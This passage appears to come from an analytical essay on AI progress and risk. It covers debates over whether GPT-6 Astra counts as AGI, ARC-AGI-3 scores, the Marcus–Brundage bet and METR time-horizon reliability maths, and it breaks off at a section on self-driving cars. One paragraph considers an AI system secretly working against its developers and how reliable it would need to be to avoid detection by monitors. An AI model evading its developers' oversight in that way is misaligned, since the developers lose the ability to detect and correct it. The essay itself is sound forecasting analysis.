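A critic can object that an argument for acting without an agreed signal would justify acting on any fear. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay remarked that the space industry has no alarm for an alien invasion either. The objection is right about the essay taken alone. If no agreed signal would appear whether AGI were two years away or fifty, then the lack of one is no reason to feel either safe or afraid. Any estimate of the chance that the danger is real has to rest on other grounds, such as Chalmers's premises or the behavior of actual systems. We have no comparable grounds for expecting an alien invasion, so *q* stays tiny and the calculation favors waiting.

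Early work might also prepare us for the wrong machines. In 2010 Chalmers discussed copying a human brain into a computer as one of the main routes to AI, and anyone who spent the following years making emulated brains safe would have little to offer the companies that now train language models. Christiano answered this objection in a 2016 essay, which *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) revisited on its tenth anniversary. Christiano argued that AGI might come from existing methods, without new insight into intelligence. If so, researchers could start on the safety problem immediately, and waiting wouldn't necessarily teach them anything that made it easier.

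Events have supported this reply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as early alignment research and became a standard part of training chatbots, though Christiano and Hinton now regard it as a temporary fix. The objection still lowers the estimated value of early work. If only a fifth of that work applies, *L* in the example falls from 100 to 20, and *q* must exceed 5% to justify the same cost.

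Repeated false alarms may also lead people to ignore a real one. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, but he later abandoned that estimate. The 2017 essay avoids this problem by giving no date, and most preparation doesn't need one. Researchers can study how to control advanced AI without telling the public that a takeover is near.

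Christiano did give dates, so he is risking more of his credibility. A quiet year would be only weak evidence against him, though many people will probably say he was wrong if nothing has happened by November 2027. Someone who gives a 10% chance of takeover expects a quiet year 90% of the time, and someone who gives 1% expects one 99% of the time, so a quiet year would favor the second person by a ratio of just 1.1 to 1. Three quiet years of development at full speed would be much stronger evidence against his 50% estimate. They would favor, by about two to one, a forecaster who had thought a takeover very unlikely.

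The most serious objection to this view is that no evidence could lower the worry, in which case it isn't a forecast. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to Christiano, noted that apart from the timing, the world Christiano described is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. Supporters can take this as a sign that events are following the expected course, but critics can reply that ten years of experience with real AI systems haven't changed the story. The timing did change in response to evidence, but towards more worry, so it remains to be seen whether good news could move it the other way.

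### What would lower the concern

People who hold this view take little reassurance from the good behavior of today's models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), considered most current models "pretty well aligned" and said he might trust one over a typical human to decide what would be best, but he remained very worried about later models. That is reasonable if the problem begins when machines become more capable than their supervisors, though it means that a long run of well-behaved models would reassure him less than an outsider might expect.

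In an interview that Reed (2026) summarized, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, thought superintelligence could arrive within two to three years and that AI companies' alignment plans might work. But he saw no compelling evidence that the plans would keep working through the transition from human-level to superhuman systems. Researchers can gather some of that evidence in advance, but they can't observe the transition before it happens.

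Slower progress would be easier to observe. Chalmers's weakest premise fails if returns diminish, so if AI did more and more of AI research and the models improved no faster, that would count against an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's question to the panel offers another test. If a skeptic published lists of feats that AI would not achieve within two years, and the lists kept proving correct, the skeptic would have shown the understanding of AI progress that Yudkowsky found missing. The lists would have to include feats that other people thought likely, because ruling out feats that nobody expects takes no special understanding.

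Christiano's estimate depends heavily on what people do. It would fall if governments or companies slowed development, although he told the Toronto audience that the risk would remain exceptionally high even then. He also wants AI companies to protect their models and methods from theft before improving them further, because otherwise a company that paused for safety could lose its work to a rival that didn't pause. By Constantin's account, he said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought fixing the companies' security would take at least months, and possibly a year.

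## Whether human-level performance has already been reached

In September 2026, two leading figures in the AI industry suggested that human-level AI was already here, although people who worry about advanced AI and people who don't usually agree that it is still to come. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. A few days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived."

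AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition or a test. According to Huxiu's Chinese article *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. He replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level idea. Huang had accepted a test once before, in March. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. Huang said he thought AGI by that measure had already arrived, then added that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable.

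Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, also rejected the claim, but mainly because she thinks AGI has no definition stable enough to judge it by.

### Five definitions and their verdicts

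OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd applied this and several other definitions to the models of spring 2026 and concluded that no model qualified. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score out of 100%, based on a psychological theory that divides human cognition into broad abilities. François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks, cares most about how efficiently a system learns new skills. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig, however, announced in 2023 that AGI was already here (Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*).

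| Definition | What a system must do | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks, as of late October | Not shown |
| Google DeepMind's levels | For "competent AGI", match the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and self-evaluation | Models are far above this level in mathematics, but weaker at judging their own work | No in spring 2026, closer now |
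| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult on all ten abilities | GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%; the project's website still showed no newer score in August 2026 | No for GPT-5, unknown for Astra |
| Chollet | Acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Astra learned a set of unfamiliar games with fewer actions than most people | Yes for those games, unproven for other skills |
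| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Do an open-ended range of tasks without direct training on them | Language models were doing this by 2023 | Yes, since 2023 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how each definition treats a system's weaknesses. Suppose ten abilities matter equally, and a machine far surpasses people at seven but reaches only 40% of the human level at the other three. It outperforms people at most things, so it would pass a test like OpenAI's. On the scale Hendrycks and colleagues use, each ability can contribute at most 10 points, so the machine would score 82% (7 × 10 + 3 × 4). Only progress on its three weaknesses would raise that score.

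OpenAI's definition also depends on things outside the AI system. Johnson observed that what counts as economically valuable varies with wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If pay rose for care work and fell for programming, a system that met the definition this year could fail to meet it next year without having changed.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reach a different verdict because they separate the range of tasks a system can attempt from how well it does them. The first large language models did most things badly, but people could ask them to do almost anything. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word in any text requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters language gains a much broader ability. Their definition of AGI doesn't depend on human-level performance, so accepting their verdict tells us little about how capable these systems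 are.

Unlike Chollet's definition, which is based on learning, OpenAI's is based on results. A company could pass OpenAI's test by training a model on examples of every common job, even if the model learned each one far more slowly than a person would. The AGI researcher Joscha Bach makes a similar complaint about today's models. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would read far less than people do and learn much better from it.

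Some of these verdicts are already out of date. In the spring, Todd listed a Pokémon game among the things children could finish but leading models couldn't. By July, one of OpenAI's models had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Todd also listed managing long projects and learning from experience over more than about a week as weaknesses, and those judgments have held up better.

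In November, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defined AGI more narrowly as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He concluded that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI. When he asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, it built a website covering 35 major works. Mollick found no major errors and thought the work would have taken people months. But the first version was joyless, the second was a children's game, and the model identified neither problem until he complained.

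Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, also asked Fable to start a business. It screened 22 ideas and produced a plan that would have impressed him had it come from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before testing whether it could run the company. An AI that plans a business well may still run it badly. Huxiu reports that a San Francisco shop run by an AI alone lost $62,000 in its first four months, after the AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave too readily.

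### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

One result Brockman promoted was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, learn what each action does and plan a way to win. To set a human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it.

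In spring, the best-known models could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize found that in the second setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

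Playing a game takes many separate requests to the model, and the two setups differ in what carries over between them. In the standard setup, Astra's private reasoning disappears after each request, so it has to rely on the notes it wrote down. The other setup uses OpenAI's own software to preserve the reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

ARC Prize's full results suggest that memory was the main obstacle. In the standard setup, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much effort it was set to put into reasoning. When the software preserved Astra's reasoning, the model scored at least 96.7% at every effort level and played much faster.

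The higher score, 99.9%, is arguably the fairer comparison with people, because a person playing the same games remembers their own reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI for relying on that score (a harness is the software around a model). The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in that setup too.

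Better software can't explain the whole improvement. In July, OpenAI found that the same two changes tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, and tripling that gives about 23%, far below 99.9%. Scores in the standard setup have also continued to rise. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Fable 5.2.

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone and admitted that it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, but it declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is far more complicated and open-ended. Under Chollet's definition, an AGI must be able to learn any skill that people can, and these games test only one kind. The foundation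 plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

### A bet on ten tasks

A broader test comes from a bet made on December 30, 2024, between Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can perform at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91% (10/11).

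A panel of judges whom Marcus and Brundage both accept will decide the bet. Ten completely separate systems would not count, though developers may adapt a system to each task using roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the bet to depend on unpredictable progress in hardware and because Brundage had followed robotics less closely.

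On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that several are within reach, although much of it is indirect. For programming, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at some easily checked tasks that take a person years, but 90% of the time only at tasks that take hours or days.

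| Task | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters without inventing anything | GPT-5 was well below people at processing images and sound in 2025 | Uncertain |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | GPT-5 was already near human level at reading | Likely |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the *New York Times*, without invented facts | Fable 5.2's Auden website had no major errors, but needed help to be engaging | Likely for accuracy, less so for style |
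| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, which are turn-based | Likely for simple games, uncertain for fast ones |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Mollick finds that invented facts are no longer Fable's main weakness, but he did not test legal work | Plausible |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Models complete very large programming tasks, but not reliably | Not yet |
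| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and nonfiction, with little or no human help | Fable did not notice when its own work was dull | Unlikely so far |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | Fable made a clever short video from one request, which is far easier than a full screenplay | Unlikely so far |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis working with Claude | Arguable |
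| Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Astra did this for a proof about fluid flow that a stronger OpenAI model had found | Likely, though the suggested test requires 20 successes out of 20 |

Even if AI managed the first six tasks and the last one, Brundage would be one short of the eight he needs to win. He would still need AI to produce a prize-winning book, a prize-winning screenplay or a Nobel-caliber discovery. The result could depend on whether the judges accept a mathematical proof as a scientific discovery, and on how much the mathematicians contributed. In January 2025, long before the results of 2026, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

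### Moving the goalposts

Once a machine could do a task, critics of AI have often decided that the task didn't require intelligence after all. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consulting firm Forrester, accuses Marcus of something similar, saying that he helped write *A Definition of AGI* and then shifted the debate to the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence.

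Marcus agreed to the ten tasks ten months before *A Definition of AGI* appeared, so the dates don't fit this accusation. But Forrester is right that some of the tasks are too hard to define human-level performance. Most well-educated adults will never write a Pulitzer-caliber book, so a machine could fail at that and still match them. Marcus and Brundage said only that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, which doesn't imply that failure would be strong evidence against it.

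Skeptics reply that the old tests were poor proxies for intelligence, since a program such as Deep Blue could win at chess without any other ability. Passing a test is good evidence of generality only if narrow systems usually fail it. If 90% of general systems would pass and only 10% of narrow ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is general by nine. If engineers then learn to build narrow systems that pass half the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.8.

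Something similar has happened to ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Nobody would call such a small model AGI, so it is fair to give good scores on the benchmark less weight than before. This reasoning is less persuasive for Astra, which can also write software and formalize proofs.

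A critic's standard is more useful if the critic set it before seeing the result, as ARC Prize did, and Marcus and Brundage did too. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who announce AGI confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. That distinction is sound, but their demand is vaguer. Unless critics specify how much flexibility would be enough, they can always ask for more.

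People who announce AGI can also lower the standard for it. OpenAI's charter still sets a demanding economic standard, and Brockman announced an "AGI era" without showing that Astra had met that standard. To its credit, Forrester wrote down its criteria in August 2025, more than a year before Astra. But the first of its four stages, "competent AGI", requires so little breadth that many researchers would call a qualifying system narrow. The system must carry out related tasks over several days, notice gaps in its own knowledge and refine its actions, but it may do all this within a specific domain and under close supervision.

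### Whether the label matters

Geoffrey Irving of Resolution has compared approaching AGI to nearing a region with vague boundaries. Travelers a thousand miles from the Alps can easily agree that they haven't arrived, but in the foothills they may argue over whether they have, even though they can all read the same altitude from a map.

Huxiu argues that the dispute proves AGI hasn't arrived, because there would be nothing to argue about if a machine had crossed the threshold. Irving's comparison suggests the opposite, since people argue most about a vague boundary when they are close to it and may keep arguing for some time after crossing it. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that AI is getting close to AGI, and weaker still because some of the people making the claims have products to sell.

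"AGI" is too vague a label to reliably trigger an action. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once contained a clause that would take effect when AGI arrived, but Huxiu reports that a fixed term has since replaced it. With a great deal of money at stake, both companies evidently preferred a fixed date.

Todd thinks the label still matters because it affects how people react. If everyone agrees that we already have AGI and life goes on much as before, they may conclude that AGI was never a big deal and ignore warnings about more capable systems. He also gives a good reason for drawing the line near human level, which is that a system that can do almost everything people can might act as an independent agent, while one with narrower abilities remains a tool.

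Someone deciding whether to worry can avoid most of this argument by asking about particular abilities. Todd suggests asking, among other questions, whether AI can automate coding, AI research or most remote work. An intelligence explosion might start from one such ability, as Chalmers argued, even if Walsh could still find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old does better.

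## How reliable a machine must be to count as human-level

A machine that completes a task once may fail at it on the next attempt. Even for a single ability, such as programming, we have to decide how often a machine must succeed before we say it can do what people do. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure that includes a success rate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) say METR's chart of rising horizons helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

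### How METR measures a time horizon

For most of 2026 METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Choose tasks with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. A long one asks for a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster, which takes about eight hours.
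2. Pay skilled people to attempt each task, and average the times of those who succeed. METR uses the geometric mean, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours.
3. Run the AI about six times on each task, and record every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the success rate from the logarithm of the human time.
5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

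The curve has a simple formula. If *s* is the machine's success rate on tasks that take people a time *t*, and *h* is its 50% horizon, then

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. *β* determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a machine has a 12-hour horizon at 50%, or a day and a half of skilled work, and a *β* of 0.6. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be shorter by a factor of 2^2.31, or about 5. The 80% horizon is therefore about 2.4 hours. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1 and the factor is about 200, so the horizon is less than four minutes.

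A horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the machine usually finishes them several times faster than people do. Repeating a task does not make it longer. METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

Other curves fit METR's data about as well but imply very different time horizons at 99% reliability. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He treated a long task as a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and assumed that the risk of failure was the same in every minute. A machine's success rate would then have a half-life, so if it completed half of all 12-hour tasks, it would complete a quarter of all 24-hour ones. Its 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes.

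Ord later dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival. It has an extra parameter, *k*, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6.

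The table applies all three curves to a machine with a 12-hour horizon at 50%.

| Required success rate | METR's curve (*β* = 0.6) | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 2.4 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 57 minutes | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 3.6 minutes | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

The longest and shortest estimates differ by a factor of about 2 at 80% and about 17 at 99%. The 99% figures are all extrapolated, not measured. Each one extends a curve from the middle of the data, where successes and failures are both common, to a region where failures are rare. Ord reported that METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but he found the Weibull more plausible in advance. He concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

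METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. To be 95% confident that a machine fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts without a failure. Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent, so the tester would need hundreds of different tasks of roughly the right length. The tasks would also have to be almost flawless, since a perfect machine would score only 99% if one task in a hundred were broken.

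Nguyen and Fithian found that, in METR's data, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, although difficulty rises steadily outside that range. The 4-minute and 10-minute estimates both fall within this range, where a slight change in a machine's success rate could move its 99% horizon from one end to the other.

Even the falling failure rate may be an illusion. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that data like METR's can't distinguish a machine that becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on from one that finds some tasks easier than others. Suppose a machine has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its overall success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks and 58% on two-hour tasks, a drop of about a fifth for one extra hour. Between four and eight hours, the success rate falls from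 45% to 36%, also about a fifth, but over four extra hours. The failure rate seems to fall because the machine has already failed at nearly all the hard tasks, even though its rate on each kind of task stays constant.

### Compounding errors

Many jobs consist of steps that must all succeed. A machine that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete all 100 steps 99% of the time, it would have to get each one right 99.99% of the time.

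A machine can complete long tasks without being nearly perfect, because an error ruins the task only if nobody repairs it. People also finish long projects by fixing mistakes. If a machine makes an error on 1% of steps and none are repaired, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. If it notices and fixes nine errors out of ten, the failure rate per step drops to 0.1%, and the chance of completing all 100 rises to 90%.

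Better recovery from errors seems to explain part of the progress so far. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* examined a sample of failed attempts by two OpenAI models. The older model, a version of GPT-4, repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for the newer o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4, though the tasks it failed were harder.

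The simple calculation can also be too optimistic, because a step may become harder when it belongs to a longer task. Zhao gave two openly available models the same problems at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, accuracy on those steps was lower when the model had to do twice as many steps in total. Longer inputs seemed to cause much of the drop. A company that tests a machine on short tasks may therefore overestimate how well it will do the same steps in a long one.

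### The latest figures

METR released its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on November 20. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's headline time horizons use a 50% success rate, so the models presumably complete such tasks about half the time. The length of tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. The models still fell short of people on work that requires judgment.

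The 12-hour horizon that people still cite is for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) warned against taking that number literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long they would take people instead of timing them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By May, METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with that suite. The November suite includes much longer tasks.

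METR's 80% horizons are far shorter than its 50% horizons. For models up to early 2025, they were between a quarter and a sixth as long. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The gap was wider for Opus 4.6, which METR first estimated in February at 14.5 hours at 50% and just over an hour at 80%, though in March it corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements. If a current model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the older ratios would give it an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours, but the ratio for Opus 4.6 would give about 3 hours.

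If the trend continues, machines will eventually become reliable at task lengths where they are now unreliable. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon, assuming a constant failure rate. The delay would be about 28 months on METR's curve with a *β* of 0.6, and 37 months on the Weibull curve.

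The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter.

Reliability on real work may also be much lower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used general benchmark scores, not METR measurements, to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use inside the companies implied 80% horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the benchmark-based horizons were still 33 and 41 times longer than those based on company data. The comparison may be unfair if some of the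 companies' tasks were impossible for anyone. But METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

### How reliable people are

People would fail a 99% standard too. The professionals METR hired failed nearly half their attempts at the longer tasks, so a machine that completed 99% of day-long software tasks would be far more reliable than they were.

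Part of that failure rate comes from how METR defined success. On one set of eight-hour research tasks, the passing score was the average people reached in about eight hours, so many of them were bound to miss it. The professionals were also new to each project. In a separate test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code, so a task that takes a contractor 12 hours might take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

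METR also ignores failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths. If one person in five finishes a task and takes an hour, METR records it as a one-hour task, even though it is probably harder than one that everybody finishes in an hour. ErnestScribbler found that counting these failures raises the machines' horizons by 28 to 47%.

Success rates seem to fall differently for people and machines as tasks get longer. Hamilton's *k* was about 0.37 for people and about 0.6 for AI. If a person and a machine each succeeded on 50% of 12-hour tasks, these values would give the machine an 86% success rate on one-hour tasks and the person 76%. On 48-hour tasks, the person would succeed 31% of the time and the machine 20%. Zhao's objection also applies here, since the difference may come from which tasks each finds hard rather than from how each handles length.

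On a long programming task, a machine can be as reliable as people if it succeeds about 50% of the time. In other jobs, such as flying an airliner, people almost never fail, so a machine would have to be far more reliable to match them.

### One success or constant success

How reliable a machine has to be for a particular use depends mostly on what failure costs. Let *V* be the value of a success to whoever is using the machine, *c* the cost of an attempt, and *f* the further loss to the user when an attempt fails. The attempt is worth making if

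*s* > (*c* + *f*) / (*V* + *f*)

A failed attempt at a proof does no harm, so *f* is zero. If an attempt costs $1 and a proof is worth $1,000, a success rate just above 0.1% is enough to make trying worthwhile. For an airline, *f* is enormous. If a crash costs a million times as much as a safe flight is worth, the machine has to succeed more than 99.9999% of the time, even if the flight costs nothing.

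Repeated attempts help a mathematician, who needs only one proof to work, but add risk for an airline, which needs every flight to succeed. Over 100 independent attempts, a machine that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If it instead succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 100 flights is also 63%.

Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can recognize a success. A computer can check a formal proof, and a hacker knows when a password works. But a hundred different diagnoses are much less helpful to a doctor who can't tell which one is right.

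The attempts also have to fail for different reasons. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every task, ten independent attempts at a task would include at least one success 99.9% of the time. If it could never do a third of the tasks, ten attempts at each would produce a success on at most two-thirds of them. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data, where all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect from independent attempts.

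Attackers can often get around this by changing targets. A criminal who wants money doesn't have to break into any particular company, just as the model behind OpenAI's October mathematics papers didn't have to solve any particular problem. Someone who needs the secrets of one well-defended laboratory has fewer alternatives.

Failure can have serious consequences for people with bad intentions. A failed break-in can alert the defenders, and someone trying to make a biological weapon may lose months of work or attract the police. An AI system that was secretly working against its developers might have to avoid detection every time, which would require very high reliability. That holds only if the developers are watching and would act on what they found, because otherwise the system could keep trying.

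In AI research, failed experiments use computing power and time, but a laboratory can discard them and keep the one improvement that works. An AI that had a useful idea in one attempt out of a hundred could therefore speed up research if each experiment took little enough computing power and time. An intelligence explosion could begin with machines much less reliable than the researchers they assist.

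For uses like these, the length of the tasks a machine can occasionally complete matters more than its 99% horizon. If its failure rate is constant, a machine with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would succeed 1% of the time at tasks that take people two working weeks. The Weibull curve gives seven weeks, and METR's curve gives about sixty. These figures are as uncertain as the ones for 99%, and they are too optimistic if there are some tasks the machine can never do.

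It makes sense to require high reliability before trusting a machine to fly a plane or treat a patient, but not before worrying about tasks such as break-ins, where criminals can easily try again after failing. At the pace METR measured in November, a machine would take 32 to 55 months, depending on the curve, to go from a 1% to a 99% success rate on break-ins of a given difficulty. Someone who waited for 99% would start worrying roughly three to five years after criminals could first use the machine.

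## Self-driving cars as a test of performance in all conditions

Driving is the best-documented case of machines taking over a job that people rarely fail at badly. Police record serious crashes, governments estimate how far people drive, and driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles on the same streets. Oren Etzioni named human-level driving as a warning sign, and Rodney Brooks used it as a lower bound on what an AGI could do. Whether cars have reached human level depends on whether that means driving more safely than people on chosen roads or driving wherever people can.

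### The levels of automated driving

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard from an association of vehicle engineers, sorts automated driving into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What a person must do | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or brakes in an emergency | Drive | Not applicable |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drive, and supervise the system | Set conditions |
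| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervise constantly | Set conditions |
| 3 | Does all the driving | Take over when the car asks | Set conditions |
| 4 | Does all the driving and brings itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong | Nothing | Set conditions |
| 5 | The same as level 4 | Nothing | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

How impressive an automation level is depends greatly on the car's operational design domain, the set conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. Driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have met the definition of level 4 for decades. A level 3 car that can handle open roads in bad weather is a much greater technical achievement, even though somebody has to be ready to take over.

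A level 5 car must be able to drive on any road in its region of the world, in any weather that a "typically skilled human driver" could reasonably handle. It need not continue through a whiteout, glare ice or a flooded road, as long as it stops somewhere safe and waits. "All conditions" therefore means all conditions that ordinary drivers can handle, which partly answers the complaint that the benchmark is stricter for machines than for people.

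The manufacturer determines a car's level from what it designed the system to do, so the level doesn't measure how well the car drives. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the current revision, is explicitly not a safety standard. A car could qualify as level 5 and still crash more often than people do. A benchmark based on driving therefore has to require both level 5 and a human standard of reliability.

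### Waymo's crash record

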